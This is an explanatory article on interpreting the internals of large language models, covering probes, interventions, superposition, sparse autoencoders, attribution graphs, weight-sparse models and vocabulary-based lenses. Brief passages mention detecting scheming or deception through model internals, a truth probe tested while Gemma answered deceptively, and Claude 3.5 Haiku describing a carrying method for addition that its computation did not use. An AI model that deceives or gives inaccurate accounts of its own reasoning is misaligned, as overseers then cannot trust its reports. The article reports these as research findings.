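# Interpreting large language models: where to start, whether one method fits all, and how much their internals can reveal

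## What is inside a language model and what it means to interpret it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Developers design the training, but they do not design the method the network learns for producing text, and they mostly do not know what it is. Interpreting a model means trying to work out that method.

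*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates two ways of studying a model. Behavioural study compares inputs with outputs and treats the model as a closed box. Mechanistic study examines the numbers inside the model and how they produce its behaviour. One reason to examine the inside is that two models can give the same answers on a test by very different means, one of which may be a brittle shortcut.

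### One prompt, from text to probabilities

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple", to illustrate how two GPT-style models recall facts. The models are a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

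Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. (The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea comes out as four: Piet, ro, Men, nea.) The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, 1,600 of them in this GPT-2. That list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, also called an MLP, and the rule for updating the stream is a plain sum:

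stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers pass information to later layers only through it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. At the position of "by", a head computes a query from the stream and compares it with a key computed at each position up to and including "by". Positions whose keys match the query better get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values (another list of numbers computed at each position) and adds the result to the stream at "by".

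The MLP processes each position separately, and its units are called neurons. A neuron multiplies the stream by its own list of input weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The neuron then adds a fixed list of output weights, scaled by that activation, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This GPT-2 has 6,400 neurons in each layer, or about 307,000 activations per token across all layers.

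After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "by" by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum (setting aside a rescaling step), with one term from each attention head, one from each MLP layer and one from the original token. A researcher can therefore calculate how much any single part directly raised the score for "Apple". This calculation leaves out the part's indirect effect through later parts, which may be larger.

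Geva and colleagues studied about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and found that recall roughly follows three steps. Early MLP layers add associations to the last token of the subject, here "Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then carry the answer there from the subject. To test this, they blocked the final position from attending to the subject over a window of layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. The last step, extraction by attention, appeared in about 70% of predictions, so the models seem to recall many facts in some other way.

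### What an outsider can see

The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the values the model computes while it processes a particular input, including the neuron activations and every state of the residual stream. Replacing "Beats Music" with another company changes the activations from that point on but none of the 1.5 billion weights. The prompt does not mention Apple, so whatever links Beats Music to Apple must be in the weights, and it appears in the activations only when a prompt makes it relevant.

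Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2 or GPT-J and compute every activation for any prompt. Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude through a website gets only the text. Most of the methods that follow need to record activations, and many need to change them, so in practice only the developer and outsiders it gives access to can use these methods on a model, unless its weights are public.

Full access to a model's internals explains little by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect the 700th number in the stream, for example, to mean anything on its own. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that are each taken to stand for one concept. Concepts have more reason to line up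 with single neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Researchers dispute whether they do, partly because of superposition, the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used a probe on BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in a blanked-out word using the text on both sides. To choose "goes" over "go" in "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies", BERT needs information that "boy" is singular. The probe multiplies each of the 768 activations at the noun's position by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the noun is singular. Its predictions were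 almost perfect at every layer.

An intervention changes an activation on purpose to see what follows. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, started from a probe of the same kind, also on BERT. The probe's weights, taken together, form a direction w in the space of activations. For an activation h, the formula

h′ = h − α (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

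removes the part of h that lies along w when α is 1, and flips it to the mirror image when α is 2. Hao and Linzen repeated the procedure to find eight such directions and pushed the activations well past the mirror image, with α at 5. Before the change at layer 8, BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7% of the time. Afterwards it chose wrongly 84.6% of the time. The same change did no harm to BERT's predictions for words that have no grammatical number, whereas a change along eight random directions made those predictions far worse. So the directions carried number and little else, and BERT's choice of verb depended on them.

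A property is decodable if some method can recover it from the model's activations, and used if the model's behaviour depends on it. Even in this small case, the noun's number was decodable in places where BERT no longer used it. Lasri and colleagues also erased the number at the noun's own position, one layer at a time. Up to layer 8, this damaged BERT's choice of verb. From layer 9 it had no effect, though the probe could still easily recover the number there. By then the information had reached the position of the blank, so BERT no longer needed the copy at the noun. A researcher who had only a probe and looked at layer 10 would have correctly found the number at the noun, but might well have wrongly concluded that BERT still needed it there.

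It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model does not use some information because an intervention had no effect. Hao and Linzen at first saw no effect from intervening in layers 10 to 12 with directions learned from activations at the subject. When they learned the directions at the verb instead and intervened at layer 12, accuracy dropped to 7.6%. An intervention that changes nothing may have missed the place or the direction that matters, or the model may hold a second copy of the information. Hao and Linzen accept that their method can never prove that a model does not use something.

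The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses extends beyond grammar. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which proposed removing a property and measuring how the model's performance changes, found that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how much the property matters for the task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that did or did not require a given property, and found that probes detected it about equally well in both. A flexible enough probe may also learn to work out the property itself, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes and compare their accuracy with the same probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels.

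Newer and larger models show the same thing, though less clearly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe for whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top hundred features on each list had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements kept out of the ranking, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the features that mattered only to the probe clearly affected the answers too. *Attention Deficits in Language Models*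 (2026) reports a starker case. In trials where the model had answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, against about 2% for guessing.

The same problem arises with "Beats Music". When Geva and colleagues translated GPT-2's state at the end of a subject into words, close to half of the top 50 were plausibly related to the subject. The words for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Some words were wrong, such as Thailand and Bangkok for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president. A question about who owns a company requires only one such association, so the others are probably irrelevant to that prompt even though they can be decoded. Blocking attention to the subject shows that something at that position matters, but not which item.

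### Three things people call an explanation

Some explanations describe what a part of the model responds to. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron or feature most strongly and names what they have in common. This takes little effort, but the label can easily be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which people gave the same direction in BERT quite different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. It also notes that the method tends to yield plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Even a correct label describes only what activates the part, not how the part affects the output.

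A causal account of one output requires more, such as testing how the output changes when an activation is replaced. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of Italy is", saving an activation, and putting it in place of the matching activation while the model processes "the capital of France is". If "Paris" turns into "Rome", that activation carried the difference between the two prompts. The test doesn't reveal how the model handles what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. A series of such tests can locate a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers usually find circuits using many examples of a task, and a circuit that fits the average well can still be a poor account of what happened on any single prompt.

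In the most demanding sense, interpreting a language model means giving a full account of its computation, including what each part does and how the parts interact on any input. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly by whether it lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Researchers have come close only with very small networks. One was a transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), which used an unexpected method based on Fourier transforms. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they named the absence of MLPs as a major weakness. Nobody has a full account of a language model that people use every day. Barez and colleagues note that in those models it is often hard to tell whether a pathway researchers have found is sufficient for a behaviour or is one of several with the same function.

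"We found the deception feature" could mean that a feature is active on texts about deception, that removing it changed one answer, or that researchers know its part in every deceptive answer. It matters which one someone means, because each claim needs much more evidence than the one before.

### Three questions and five views

Researchers disagree about whether to start with a model's parts, with something that can immediately be put into words, or with a practical problem. They also disagree about whether one general-purpose method could extract most of what a model contains or whether each task will need its own tool. A third disagreement is about how much any method could ever extract, including what researchers could learn from a model's internals about its training text and the world that produced that text.

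Five views give different answers:

- Take the model apart into its smallest meaningful parts, often with sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active features), and work up from there to the whole computation.
- Read internal states through the model's own vocabulary, using a lens, which is a fixed map from an intermediate activation to a ranked list of words.
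- Train a model to describe activations in ordinary language, and check the description by having a second model rebuild the activation from the text alone.
- Start from a practical problem, such as catching a model that hides something, and use whichever method helps most.
- Accept that a full understanding of a large model is out of reach, and decide what to aim for instead.

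## The case for taking the model apart into its smallest meaningful parts

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a neural network to a computer program available only in compiled form. The weights are like machine instructions, and understanding the network means working out what those instructions do. An engineer who understands a program this way can answer questions about it that nobody anticipated. People who want the same for language models start with the most basic units they can find, and with small models, which they might be able to finish explaining. They look for one general way to split up a network, so that the same parts can be used to answer every later question. They also aim to explain everything the model does, although Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who argues for this approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), grants that this might be impossible.

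### The circuits programme

The approach goes back to Chris Olah, who worked on it at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), a talk about image models, Olah divided the job into understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters because we can't make much sense of a weight until we know what the two neurons it connects respond to.

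In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried this on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights join features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves. Each of these neurons is active when a curve at a particular angle appears in its part of the image. It gets its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights from those detectors are arranged along a curve, so the neuron responds to short matching pieces at each point. Detectors for curves that bend the opposite way have negative weights. Few explanations of any part of a network are good enough to rebuild the part from, but Olah's team set all the weights by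 hand, following their description, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the real ones.

Other neurons were much harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues saw how such a mixture can arise. One layer had a detector just for cars, which looked for windows above wheels. The next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

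When the same group turned to language models, they found some neurons with a clear meaning, but most seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts (how mixed neurons are is again in dispute). By 2023, superposition had become the main obstacle. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated it as the problem to solve first and left how to scale up for later.

### Why anyone would want all of it

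One of Gao's two reasons for pursuing such an ambitious goal is that understanding a model's mechanisms can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether the model is scheming. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the picture that builds up can be badly wrong. A debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were false.

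The other reason is that future models will probably look very different from today's, so a safety technique that works now may stop working. Someone who knows why it works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail than someone who knows only that it has worked so far.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, which would very probably reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers could scan a model, change its training and scan it again. Interpretability might also let them use AI where the law requires an explanation, as with mortgage decisions. Amodei bet that such a scan would arrive within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried that very powerful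 AI might arrive before the scan did.

A scan like this requires less than Gao's full understanding, but it would still have to cover nearly everything in the model, because a search that misses most of the features can't rule out a dangerous one. This is the best argument for completeness, though it is a very demanding standard.

Gao thinks the field can at least measure how far it has to go. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from its description, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. On the strictest versions of such tests, Gao writes, every existing method scores exactly zero, so researchers use weaker tests. By the standard that supporters of this view set themselves, then, nobody had yet fully explained anything in a language model. Gao sees the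 scores as good news because they leave a lot of room for measurable progress.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how superposition works. Suppose a model has to store three features but has only two numbers to store them in. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

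The model stores features by adding the directions of the active ones. To read a feature back, it multiplies each coordinate of the stored point by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces any negative result with zero. This multiply-and-add operation is a dot product. The dot product of any two different feature directions here is −0.5, which is the interference between them.

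| Active features | Stored point | Reading before negatives are cut | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so setting negative values to zero removes it and the reading is exact. When two are active, each reads as half its true value. When all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

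So the scheme works only if features are sparse, or inactive most of the time. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Among inputs with any active feature, only about 1% have more than one, and the scheme fails only on those. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third would fail on about a third of such inputs. But if each feature were active half the time, both schemes would fail on 57% of such inputs.

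Small networks trained on this kind of task find the same solution by themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the standard set-up as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the list of features, W squeezes it into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ reads it back out, and ReLU cuts the negatives. For some sizes, the directions in W form regular polygons, of which the triangle above is the simplest. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained such networks with 20 features and five dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it packed in more of them at overlapping angles.

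The trade is much better in language models because they have thousands of dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Each pair can then interfere far less than in the triangle.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features this way, researchers need to recover the hidden directions from its activations rather than study individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder does this using activations collected from one place in the model over a large amount of text.

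1. The encoder turns each activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). Each number in f shows how strongly one learned feature is active.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of the directions of the active features (plus a constant).
3. Training minimises the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The squared difference punishes poor reconstruction, and the sum punishes activity, with λ setting the balance. The columns of W_d have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could escape the penalty by shrinking f and stretching the columns.

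The triangle shows why the penalty matters. Four features pointing up, down, left and right could also rebuild every stored point exactly. But to rebuild the point for feature 2 alone, they would need 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for a penalty of 1.37λ. The true direction can rebuild the same point by itself, for a penalty of λ. So when features are sparse, the description with the lowest penalty tends to use the directions that the model uses.

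Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". When Anthropic turned up another feature, Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei believes that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3% at most. Two further questions are whether the learned features are stable and whether they beat simpler tools on practical tasks.

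### From features to a wiring diagram

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model computes the next state. Transcoders are a variant designed to describe that computation. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output through a few active features, so it can replace the layer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the features there are

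aˡ = JumpReLU(Wₑˡ xˡ)

where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predicted output of the MLP at layer l adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one. The loss again combines squared error with a sparsity penalty, this time λ Σ tanh(c ‖W_d,i‖ aᵢ). The tanh function levels off, so a very active feature costs little more than a fairly active one, and the penalty comes closer to counting the active features.

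Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts tried. These prompts were harder than average, since the original got them right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors build up from layer to layer, so the replacement model is a poor basis for studying the original.

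So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues patch the replacement model. They calculate the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention weights at the original model's values for that prompt. The patched version then gives exactly the same output as the original. In it, the effect of feature s on a later feature t is the activation of s times a weight between the two, and the total input to t is the sum of these effects.

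An attribution graph shows how a model's features affect one another and the output for one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows are the effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Researchers remove the least important parts, which typically leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and then group related features by hand. They then change the features in the original model to check whether its output shifts as the graph predicts.

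### What the graphs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model then output "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route.

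Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. That line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended in "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan ahead.

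To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to get its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which the graph did not show. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text with no visible sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the journal's volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead.

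The *Polymer* case is good evidence for starting with the parts. A probe can test whether a model represents something only if someone has already thought of it, and few people would have thought to look for addition in a list of references. Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, and will get harder as models improve.

These are selected successes, though. The graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a share they say is hard to measure precisely. They also say that even in the successful cases, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

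### What the graphs leave out

The error terms stand for whatever the transcoder failed to capture. They have arrows leading to other nodes but none leading in, so a researcher who traces an answer back to an error term can go no further. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one example, a user asked in misspelled, oddly capitalised text for a program to steal passwords, and the model refused. Nearly every node on the garbled words was an error term, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request. Someone checking a model's safety would want to understand how it handles unusual input like this.

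Attention causes a different problem. Because the method copies the attention weights, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature marking B as the correct option. The graph did not show the main step, which was how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

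The patched model may also produce the right output through different steps from the original's. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

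### Training models that are easier to take apart

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

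The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer is active on any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Holding everything outside the circuit constant left the model's performance intact, and removing the circuit badly damaged it.

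An account this detailed can predict the model's mistakes. A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If this is right, a long enough list should dilute the signal and cause an error, which is what happened.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became simpler but the model got worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had simpler circuits and predicted text better. But the team struggled to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

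Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

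*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Transcoders approximate what a layer does with a function of a different form, which makes it hard to relate their features to the actual weights. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

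W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the input lies along one direction, V_c, and writes that amount along another, U_c. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so training favors pieces with particular properties. The pieces must add up to the original weights, together with a small correction term. As few as possible should matter for any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* checked this with random removals. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the removals that do the most damage, which makes the test much harder to pass by luck.

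The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. The method could also split up attention layers, where it found computations spread over several heads. As a further test, the researchers used what they had learned to hand-edit the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended. These results address two weaknesses of attribution graphs, but in a model far smaller than Haiku.

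### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

One objection to starting with small models is that large ones may work differently. Gao replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers could learn from small models which patterns to expect, and so make the next model easier to explain. Building an interpretable GPT-1 would show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. By this argument, a method can be worth developing even if it will never work on the largest models. But the argument requires the patterns to recur across models, as the third claim of *Zoom In* proposed. In 2020, the evidence for that claim was anecdotal, consisting of curve detectors and a few other simple features that appeared in several image networks.

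Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in their two-layer models, are the standard example from language models. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Sally". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits this discovery with leading to better state space models, a different type of network.

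Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete the same kind of sentence, and its attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, which is what an induction head would produce. But the graph can't show whether the model found "Sally" by matching the two uses of "Aunt", because that matching happens in the attention weights. The larger model therefore couldn't be confirmed by this method to work the same way as small models, even for their best-known mechanism.

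Addition is a better case, because Ameisen and colleagues found the same overall structure in Haiku and in their 18-layer model, though it was clearer in Haiku. The bracket-counting error also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that the sparse model's method was not a quirk of sparse training. But those ordinary models were small too, so this is little evidence about larger models.

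However, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku shared more active features across languages than a smaller model did when both processed the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. The difference was especially large between languages with different scripts. A researcher who had studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much of Haiku's processing is independent of language.

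The sparse models also became harder to explain as the tasks got harder. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, while those of the bracket-counting circuit have about 1,500. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket-counting circuit without already knowing the task. They hope that AI can do much of the work for larger models, but they accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case better tools would not be enough.

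## The case for reading internal states through the model's own vocabulary

A language model already turns its internal numbers into words with a matrix that converts the final state of the residual stream into a score for every token. Some researchers start from that matrix and describe an activation by the words it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. They don't have to train a dictionary of features or guess what each feature means. They accept that they will miss anything the model represents but could not easily express in words.

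### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. It multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the final matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well near the end of a model, where the last few layers add little. Geva and colleagues used the same method to find "Marvel" and "Stark" in GPT-2's state after "Iron Man".

The logit lens assumes that a direction stands for the same word at every depth, which is often false in earlier layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested the logit lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in the first 58% of layers it gave fragments such as "vah"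 and "valea".

An earlier fix, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" from layer 38 onward, mostly in place of "Mars". It predicted the answer well, but that is little help to someone who wants to see the intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built their lens on cause and effect instead of prediction. Suppose a researcher adds a small change δ to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer stream at position t and at every later position t′. If δ is small enough, the shift is proportional to it:

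shift at t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. Each entry measures how much one number in the final stream changes per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up a general tendency to say a word with the particular use that the prompt makes of it. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" should raise the score for "8". In a story about a dusty attic it might raise "web" instead. Effects like these differ from text to text and tend to average out, while the tendency to say "spider" at some point remains. So the lens uses an average:

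J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The standard version averages over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. To read an activation, the lens replaces all the later layers with this one matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the final matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

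In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While Claude is still processing that sentence, the top words include "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose is 1,000 mg, they include "safe" and "safely".

The same matrix also gives each word a direction, v = J_ℓᵀu, where u is the list of numbers the model uses to score that word at the end. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, because averaging is linear, a small push along v raises the word's score more, on average across contexts, than an equal push in any other direction. This makes v useful for interventions.

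### From spider to ant

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it at intermediate layers.

A readout like this shows only that "spider" is decodable. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant":

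c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of V are the directions for "spider" and "ant". V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, computes how much of each the activation contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the part of it perpendicular to both directions would stay the same. Taking the activation's dot product with each direction would give the wrong amounts, because word directions aren't perpendicular to each other. If the two directions had length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, the activation's dot product with the "ant" direction would be 2.3 instead of 0.5.

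After the swap, at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the right new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swaps of intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of answers, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the first kind of swap doesn't work by changing the answer directly. If it did, because the direction for "ant" contained a little of "6", both kinds should start to work at the same depth. In another test, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

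Attribution graphs led to a similar conclusion about Dallas, Texas and Austin, but they required a transcoder with 30 million features. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix per layer, and ten passages were enough for it to beat the logit and tuned lenses. Unlike an attribution graph, the lens doesn't show how the model got from one concept to the next.

### A small space for report and reasoning

Typically only about 25 word directions are active above chance level at any one position. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations that a few word directions, usually 25 at most, can build when each has a positive weight. The limit matters because there are more words than dimensions, so an unlimited mixture could rebuild any activation. (Barez and colleagues use the name for a range of layers, which is something else.)

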